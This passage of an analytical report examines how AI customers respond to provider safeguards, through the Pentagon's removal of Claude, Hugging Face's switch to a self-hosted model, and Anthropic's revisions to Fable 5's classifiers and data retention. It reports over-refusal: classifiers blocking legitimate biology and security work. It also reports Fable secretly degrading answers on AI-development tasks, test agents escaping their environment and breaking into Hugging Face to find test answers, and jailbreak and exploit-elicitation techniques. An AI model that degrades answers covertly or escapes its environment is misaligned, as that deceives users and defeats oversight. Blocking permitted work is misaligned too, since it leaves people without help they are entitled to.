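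Menlo's 11% switching rate is also weaker evidence of loyalty than it appears. Most of those companies may have had too few blocked requests to leave over them. The figure may also leave out companies that added a second supplier for a few tasks, since they haven't necessarily "switched vendors".

### Claude's rise in the App Store

A public stand on principle could also win customers who had never read a usage policy. The best-known example came after Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude. The next day, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing the market research firm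 Sensor Tower, reported that Claude had never before passed ChatGPT in US phone downloads. Fortune (2026) reported that by 2 March, daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year.

Claude had already climbed most of the way up the App Store chart before the order. Sensor Tower ranked it 131st among US iPhone apps at the end of January, around the top 20 for much of February, and sixth by the middle of the final week, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store*. Anthropic's account in EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* was slightly more favourable, with Claude 42nd on 8 February and in the top ten almost every day after that. The broadcaster KQ2 mentioned other reasons for the attention, including product updates that had unsettled software investors and a Super Bowl advert aimed at OpenAI.

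The dispute may still explain a larger share of the downloads than of the places gained, because the last few places are usually the hardest to gain. Anthropic had also rejected the Pentagon's terms before Friday, so the dispute could have caused some of the earlier rise too. But the effect was limited, since ChatGPT remained first on Android in the United States and Claude was fourth.

All of this is weak evidence about API contracts. Someone can download a free app in a minute, keep ChatGPT on the same phone and never open Claude again. A company would have to approve a supplier, sign a contract and test its prompts before it could start using Claude through the API. Anthropic said its paid subscribers had more than doubled during the year, which is somewhat better evidence because those people spent money. But that count starts in January and still covers app users.

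More importantly, the new users were applauding a limit on the military that didn't restrict their own work. A drug developer whose biology questions trigger a classifier may admire Anthropic's stand and still send those questions to another model.

A principled stand can also drive buyers away. Emil Michael, a US defence undersecretary, objected to a supplier with a policy preference "baked into the model", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Some consumers admired this feature, but he regarded it as a defect that made the product unreliable. Better evidence would come from comparing the rates at which non-government API customers signed and renewed contracts before and after the refusal.

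### Trust in what?

When customers say they trust a provider, they may mean that its service stays online, that it protects their data, that its answers are good, or that it prevents misuse. A company can be happy to pay for the first three while only tolerating the provider's efforts to prevent misuse.

Misuse rules can even worsen reliability, output quality and data security. A blocked request affects software that needs an answer much as an outage would, and a fallback to a weaker model lowers the quality of the output. Storing prompts to detect misuse creates another copy of the customer's data to secure. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that banks and other regulated firms objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule because of who would see the data rather than because of misuse review itself. The rule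 kept those firms from using the models.

Anthropic's success doesn't show how much strictness helps keep customers, because for much of this period the company had both strict rules and, at least for coding, the best model. Customers may have stayed because of the rules or in spite of them. Separating the two would require seeing whether customers stay when a provider tightens a rule without changing its model, or when a strict provider falls behind for long enough that they have time to leave. Kahn reports that OpenAI and Google models beat Claude on some benchmarks in late 2025, but Anthropic retook the lead on most of them within weeks, too soon for most large companies to have switched.

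A provider that lost its lead for longer might find it harder to keep customers. Kahn found that most businesses would pay more for even a slight advantage in accuracy on essential tasks, but he expected this to change if the gap between models narrowed. Rob Thomas of IBM, which uses Claude alongside other models in a coding tool, told him that building on Claude alone would probably have made the tool too expensive. If a rival's model were equally good and cost the same, the (1 − q) term in the switching rule would be zero, and only the cost of moving would stop customers from leaving when their work was blocked.

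Anthropic also hopes that competition will push other companies to adopt its safety practices, which TIME's *Inside Anthropic* described in 2024 as a "race to the top". Daniela Amodei's account of competitors copying Claude's guardrails is an example. If she is right, customers who leave will find fewer lax providers to go to. But competitors have a commercial reason to copy only the safeguards that buyers ask for, such as resistance to manipulation by the public, and not rules that block a paying customer's own work. The rules that a strict provider enforces alone will therefore tend to be the ones its customers like least.

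## How fast two customers left: Hugging Face and the Pentagon

In 2026, two customers of American AI companies met restrictions they would not accept. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, needed to analyse an attack on its systems and moved that one job to another model within a week. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on military use. At the end of February, it ordered its staff to stop using Claude, and it did not report finishing until October.

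### One job, moved within a week

The attackers were AI agents. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, explained for SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, that OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals of hacking requests for the test. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the test's answers. Their activity over about four days produced more than 17,000 recorded events.

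Hugging Face wanted other AI models to read that log, reconstruct what the agents had done, list the credentials they had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The requests had to include large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. Hugging Face did not name the providers. If Anthropic was among them, its usage policy would probably have allowed the work, since it permits security research on a customer's own systems.

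The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, the same week it detected the intrusion, so the failed attempt, the change of model and the analysis took a few days at most. The company said it had done in hours what would usually take days. That compares AI agents with slower ways of investigating, so it doesn't show whether one of the hosted models would have done better than GLM-5.2.

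The move was quick partly because analysing a log is a single job. The team could read the results itself and didn't have to rebuild a product around a new model. It also had no new supplier to approve, because it did the work in-house. This kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own systems, which the company counted as a second benefit. Unlike most companies, Hugging Face has staff who work with open models for a living, and it had the hardware to run one. Readers who commented on the disclosure disagreed about what a small firm would need. One feared it would take an eight-processor server, while another thought four of Nvidia's Spark desktop machines would be enough.

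Even Hugging Face had not prepared for this. It advised other companies to choose and test, before an attack, a model that they can run themselves. Lee gave the same advice, and warned that a process for requesting exceptions from a provider does not replace a tested model. Verified access helps a security team only if the provider has approved the team before the attack begins. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that a company under attack also can't risk having a provider flag its account. Delangue's business depends on open models and Lee was promoting his own post-mortem, but their advice follows fairly directly from what happened.

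Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and sent its feedback to the providers. It also kept its access to hosted models, so its exit was partial and involved one task.

Hugging Face complained that the attacker had no usage policy to obey while its own investigators ran into guardrails. At the time, it did not know that the attack came from OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in OpenAI's own test. The attack is therefore poor evidence about how well the safeguards on commercial models stop criminals.

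### The two limits Anthropic kept

The Pentagon had far more work to move. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to get clearance for top-secret projects, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

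Anthropic had already loosened its usage policy for the Pentagon to allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon's version banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and Claude Gov's monitoring could record a risk score but not block anything. Hugging Face had the reverse problem, because a technical block stopped work that the written rules probably allowed.

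In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's new AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, which left little room to compromise with any one supplier.

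An argument about a military operation worsened the dispute. A senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In court, the Pentagon complained about what appears to be the same conversation. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use in question. The official also told Axios that the Pentagon would need "an orderly replacement" if it cut off Anthropic.

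At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms linked to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which he would have had little reason to do if the Pentagon could easily replace Claude.

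Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude. Defence contractors had to certify that they had stopped using it, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*.

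### The forecast and the phase-out

Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, said he expected minimal disruption from the switch away from Anthropic. He described workflows on the leading models as "very similar" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon had already deployed OpenAI's models in the previous few weeks, and Google's Gemini was next. Michael conceded that Claude was particularly good at coding.

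Staff and contractors gave Reuters a much gloomier account, which Military Times published. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and identify targets, contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software around another model. One official said staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some data searches that Claude used to do. Developers expected to lose agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. A contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

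The phase-out took longer partly because some people delayed on purpose, so a company whose staff wanted to leave might have moved faster. A Pentagon technologist said that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline.

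By May, Michael himself had told an audience in Washington that connecting a model to classified systems took a lot of work, so he couldn't "just turn on a few other models that easily" (Defense One, 2026). He promised that the military would never again depend on one AI vendor. Tyler Sweatt, who runs Second Front, a company that helps technology companies meet the requirements for secure Pentagon networks, told Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, that demand had increased massively since the designation. In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

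On 10 September, after the deadline had passed, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest of the classified work would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both.

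Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. This gap reflects the limits of the government's systems more than the quality of the replacement models. GenAI.mil offered no API access, and the official could not build agents on it or connect it to an inbox, restrictions that would have made Claude less useful too.

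The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline). They also said Claude was embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that Maven had moved months earlier. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the time it took to remove Claude showed that such models were "not just plug and play".

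Michael was too optimistic, and so far Saunders looks too pessimistic. The Pentagon missed its late-August deadline by about five weeks, but it reported finishing in a little over seven months, well short of Saunders's 12. How much work was lost is harder to judge, because neither side offered measurements. Michael was defending a decision he had helped make, and many of the critics were anonymous users who liked Claude. Still, the critics gave specific examples of lost tools and slower work, and Michael's own remarks in May make it hard to believe the disruption was minimal.

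### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once it was deployed. Neither side disputed the Pentagon's ordinary right to stop buying Claude, and Lin stressed that it was free to choose another AI vendor.

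The government won the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require bad intent, only the possibility that Claude would fail to cooperate during an operation. The judges relied partly on the government's account that Claude had refused questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

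The refusals were apparently those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, which the California court also considered. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The false positive became part of the legal case for excluding Anthropic from military work, even though the company had corrected it by then.

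The designation also forces other customers to leave. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), federal contractors and subcontractors that rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic gets the ruling overturned. A contractor may need to remove Claude from its Pentagon work even if it has had no trouble with the model.

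On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They argued that no company could keep safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse's (2026) *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases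 since 2018.

### What the replacement suppliers agreed to

Switching suppliers may not have freed the Pentagon from the two bans that Anthropic had refused to drop. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, according to Scientific American. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. But OpenAI (2026) also listed three uses that it would not permit: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's bans.

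OpenAI tried to reconcile these positions by relying on existing law and its own technical controls. In published answers quoted in *Perfectly Transparent*, OpenAI said that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not loosen it. OpenAI also said that it would supply the models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field, where the military might use them in autonomous weapons. It would operate and update its own classifiers, and its staff would stay involved.

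Critics doubted these assurances. The Intercept (2026) observed that OpenAI was asking the public to trust its account without proof. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim that the deal prevents mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best". The problem is uses that are legal but that Anthropic's contract would have banned. Amodei objected that current law allows AI surveillance on a scale lawmakers did not foresee. If he is right, a contract that relies on current law permits some of that surveillance, leaving only OpenAI's classifiers and staff to prevent it. It's unclear whether they could block a lawful use without breaching the "all lawful purposes" clause.

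The Pentagon gained freedom on paper but may have lost some in technical terms, because OpenAI claims more control over the military's use of its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. This is odd for a customer that objected to giving any vendor a veto. Perhaps the Pentagon expects that OpenAI's safeguards will never block anything it wants to do, or perhaps the wording of the two bans mattered less than the quarrel around them. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation supports the second explanation, as does an email Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying of their draft contract that "we are very close here".

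The Pentagon also signed contracts with Google and xAI, which should contain the "any lawful use" clause under Hegseth's January order. If OpenAI's classifiers block a task, staff can try Gemini or Grok, so the most permissive of the three sets the practical limit. It therefore matters a great deal whether Google and xAI kept technical safeguards like OpenAI's. OpenAI claimed that other AI companies had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" in such work, but it was comparing itself with competitors.

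Michael has since described Anthropic's restrictions as going well beyond the two bans at issue in the negotiations. On 20 November he told CNBC that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have had contractors on Anthropic's standard policy in mind, but a weapons maker could not escape that policy's ban on developing weapons by switching to OpenAI's ordinary API, since OpenAI's standard policy has the same ban.

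### Why one move took days and the other months

| | Hugging Face | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Safeguards blocked work that the written rules probably allowed | Contract banned two uses, with no technical block |
| Work moved | Analysis of one attack log | Intelligence analysis, coding, planning and support for operations |
| Integration | Little or none | Workflows in Maven and agents that staff had built |
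| Approval | The company's own decision | Certification for military and classified networks |
| Substitute's quality | Good enough for the job | Disputed: staff called Claude the best, while Michael said users preferred ChatGPT |
| Time | Less than a week | A little over seven months |

The amount of work explains only part of the difference in speed. Hugging Face processed a large log quickly because its analysts needed one set of answers, which they could check. Maven's software used Claude's answers in later steps, so Palantir had to change and test those steps too. A small business with one deeply integrated product could face the same kind of delay as the Pentagon, though on a smaller scale.

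Approval probably slowed the Pentagon less than it would slow some private companies. The military certifies its own systems and its leaders wanted this change urgently, whereas a hospital or bank can't hurry an outside regulator. Few private customers need approval for classified networks, though. The Pentagon had also started looking for substitutes early, by inviting OpenAI, Google and xAI to offer their models before it finished with Anthropic.

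Hugging Face needed a substitute that was good at the blocked task, and GLM-5.2 was. The Pentagon needed models that could do everything Claude had been doing, although Anthropic was blocking none of that work. The Pentagon had used Claude under the same two bans from the beginning. Suppose the replacements were 95% as good as Claude and switching lost the Pentagon 10% of Claude's value over the period. By the earlier switching rule, leaving entirely would be worthwhile only if Anthropic blocked more than 15% of the work. The Pentagon could instead have kept Claude for permitted work and bought another model for the two banned uses.

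Its defenders give a reason for rejecting that option. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. On this view, the problem was that Anthropic or its model might later refuse something important. A second supplier would reduce that risk but not remove it, because switching models in the middle of an operation could be impossible. The argument would be stronger if Anthropic had been able to interfere with Claude Gov after delivery, but the government eventually conceded that Anthropic could not. Claude Gov could still refuse a request, but OpenAI's model could too.

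The Pentagon also had powers that ordinary customers lack. It could order contractors to drop the same supplier, and the president threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out, though Amodei had already offered to help with the move. The Pentagon kept using Claude for seven months while it prepared the replacements. A business banned by its provider might lose access the same day and have to do all of this work with nothing running in the meantime.

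Even these powers did not make every Anthropic model replaceable. In April, during the phase-out, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, started using Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking skills, according to news reports cited in the California case. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix software vulnerabilities. When CNBC asked him in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he ruled out war activities, supply chain work and the things that Anthropic refuses to do. His denial was narrower than the department's October statement that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

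## What Anthropic changed after customers objected to Claude Fable 5

Most companies can't order their contractors to drop a supplier, as the Pentagon did, and few have Hugging Face's experience of running open models, but they can still complain and threaten to buy elsewhere. Many people objected to the restrictions on Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic revised several of them over the next five months. In some cases it gave something up, and in others it kept the protection while annoying fewer customers.

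Customers can't easily tell a concession from a precision gain. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and a safety classifier catches 99 of them while also blocking 50,000 harmless requests. The provider could make the classifier less sensitive, so that it blocks only 10,000 harmless requests but catches only 95 harmful ones. That is a concession, because five harmful requests now get through instead of one. If the provider instead retrains the classifier to block 10,000 harmless requests and still catch 99 harmful ones, that is a precision gain. Customers would see the same 80% fall in false positives either way.

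### The restrictions at launch

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners because it is good at hacking. To sell the model to everyone, Anthropic added new classifiers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) and the development of frontier AI models.

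The cyber classifiers covered offensive security work in general, and the biology classifiers caught most biology or chemistry questions. A journalist asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after launch and got an answer from a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

Anthropic expected many of these false positives. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and that Fable's margin was much larger than any earlier model's. The margin helps against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its safeguards into allowing something they should block. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the classifier's boundary, and if the margin is wide, the attacker gets answers to requests that were probably harmless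 anyway.

Published figures for how often Fable's safeguards triggered range from 0.03% to nearly 100% because they measure different things. At launch, Anthropic put the overall average at less than 5% of sessions. The limits on frontier AI development alone affected 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives results from two companies that test models. Artificial Analysis saw Fable fall back to the weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

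A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request is lower than 5%. If every session had 20 requests and each was equally likely to trigger a block, about 0.26% of requests would trigger one. But the average includes many people who never ask about biology or security. A company that works in those fields should expect a result much closer to the one from Vals AI.

### Why a fallback keeps customers

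When a classifier blocked a request in Anthropic's own apps, the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the app told the user. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default, and developers have to turn on the fallback or build their own.

A fallback greatly weakens the case for a partial exit. In the earlier example, the provider blocked 3% of work worth $100,000 a month, and a substitute did that work 90% as well. The customer spent $1,000 on routing to recover $2,700. If the fallback's answers are a fraction f of full quality, the customer already gets fbV from them, so sending those tasks elsewhere adds only (q − f)bV. With f at 0.85, the gain is (0.9 − 0.85) × 3% × $100,000 = $150. Routing still costs $1,000, so the customer would lose money by sending the tasks elsewhere.

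The result depends on how much work the provider blocks and how well the fallback does that work. The table shows the customer's monthly gain from routing, after the $1,000 cost, with the substitute's quality still at 0.9.

| Fallback quality (f) | 3% blocked | 20% blocked | 60% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fallback) | $1,700 | $17,000 | $53,000 |
| 0.5 | $200 | $7,000 | $23,000 |
| 0.85 | −$850 | $0 | $2,000 |

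With 3% of the work blocked, the fallback needs to be only about 57% as good as the full model to keep the customer from routing. The fallback discourages full exit even more. If the provider blocked everything and the fallback answered it all at 85% of the full model's quality, the customer would still get $85,000 a month, compared with $83,000 from moving to the substitute.

However, f varies across blocked tasks. Opus 4.8 can explain what a protein is about as well as Fable can, so a mistaken block on an easy question does the user almost no harm. Anthropic uses Opus as the fallback because it is less capable at dangerous work. The system card reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of exploit development. The fallback is therefore worst for professionals whose legitimate work resembles an attack, and they have the most reason to switch providers.

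Customers who use Fable for a mix of tasks may hardly notice its safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the latest Fable and Mythos models, which differ only in their safeguards, on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

### The hidden limits on AI development

At launch, Anthropic didn't tell users when it limited Fable's help with developing frontier AI. Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers worse. The original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, listed several methods, including changing the user's prompt and using steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal activity while it runs. The limits applied to work such as building systems for training large models and designing AI chips.

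Keeping the limit secret probably made it more effective against competitors, who would get poor answers with no sign that they should rephrase the question or try another provider. But customers can't move only the limited tasks to another provider if they don't know which tasks those are. An honest customer who got a bad answer also couldn't tell whether Anthropic had made it bad on purpose.

This explains how such a rare restriction could cause so much anger. If it affected 0.03% of the work in the earlier example, the customer would lose at most $30 a month. But if the customer no longer trusted Fable and spent 2% of the work's value on extra checks, those checks would cost $2,000 a month.

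Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" was misaligned, meaning it did not do what its user wanted. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Anthropic gave in to the objections on the evening after the launch. It replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 and updated the system card on 11 June. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

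Anthropic stopped keeping the restriction secret but left it in place. If the spokesperson's warning was right, the change also made the restriction less precise, at least for a while. The episode is weak evidence that customers can influence a provider by threatening to leave, because the best-known critics were researchers and policy experts rather than large customers threatening to cancel contracts. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, which gave it another reason to end a public dispute quickly.

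### A stricter cyber classifier

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after the export-control suspension, it produced more of the false positives that customers had complained about. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked this technique more than 99% of the time, although the company had found in its own tests that weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

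Anthropic made the classifier stricter while it was working with the US government to get the export controls lifted. The change did not concede anything to customers or make the classifier more precise for them. Anthropic accepted more complaints from customers when they and the government wanted different things. A customer can take away only its own business, whereas the government had caused Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone.

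Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. The system card for Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The card defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. This appears to exclude harmless requests that fall within the deliberate safety margin, although a customer whose request was blocked would count those too. Anthropic had widened that margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking.

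Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the drop came from blocking fewer harmless requests. Anthropic measured it in its chat app, its coding tool and its Cowork product, so API customers, who may send a different mix of requests, could see a larger or smaller change.

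Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Opus 4.8 still answers blocked cyber requests, while the newer Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Security customers meet fewer blocks, but each new version of Fable widens the gap between the model they pay for and the older one that handles their blocked work.

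### Fewer biology blocks, for some users

On 7 August, Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier and said the change reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules for which biology content the classifier should block, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then created new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still generally block harmful research and dual-use research, which could help either a legitimate researcher or someone making a weapon.

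Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and healthcare workers could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. If 85 of every 100 blocked requests had been everyday questions and the other 15 had been dual-use research, unblocking all the everyday questions would have reduced blocked requests by 85% without helping drug developers.

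The change mostly improved precision, because the new classifier could distinguish between requests that the old one had treated alike. It was also a small concession, since Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving into the old safety margin, and a narrower margin gives less protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives as quickly as it could, so customers' complaints may have affected when it made the change more than whether it did. The company said waiting for a better classifier would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months.

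Biology blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.1 blocked biology about as often as the August version of Fable 5, roughly 9% of the original blocks remained (0.15 × 0.6). Those blocks still cover most biology research.

### The retention rule and its replacement

The fallback could not help customers who objected to the 30-day retention rule, because Anthropic stored every Fable request, whether or not a classifier blocked it. The rule kept banks and other regulated firms from using the new models and led Microsoft to restrict its employees' use of them, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

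Customers told Anthropic that they objected partly because they had to notify all of their own clients and update contracts each time they trusted another company with their data. They also had internal rules on how to store and audit sensitive data.

In an August risk report, Anthropic called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests, but it also predicted that the rule would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

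OpenAI announced a different approach the following week, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns of misuse across several conversations, but customers can keep the data on infrastructure they control or have OpenAI store it encrypted with their keys. If the system finds a problem, it sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned a broader release in September.

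On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company describes a system that works as follows:

1. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules.
2. Anthropic's automated monitoring analyses a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons or the use of stolen login details.
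3. If the monitoring finds something suspicious, it alerts the customer.
4. The customer's own staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

Customers can choose the storage, encryption and automated-review options separately. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

This redesign keeps most of what Anthropic said it needed, since monitoring can still connect requests made days apart. Anthropic gave up possession of the data and, for customers who choose fully automated review, the right to have its staff investigate. That seems a reasonable trade when the threat is a thief who has stolen a bank's login details, because the bank also wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the alert goes to the organisation that caused it. Anthropic's announcement does not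 explain what happens if a customer ignores an alert. In theory, OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI receives the signal.

Anthropic made a clearer concession when it temporarily offered eligible customers zero data retention. In August, it had called retention essential for its strongest models, but a few weeks later it let some customers use those models without it. For those customers, Anthropic can no longer look for attacks spread over many requests.

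Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes the new system as a response to customer pushback. Anthropic largely agrees, and presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Competition from OpenAI probably mattered too, but it can't explain the whole design. Anthropic said it had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and it could hardly have done that in the roughly two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's announcement may have had more influence on when Anthropic announced the system and on its decision to offer zero retention in the meantime.

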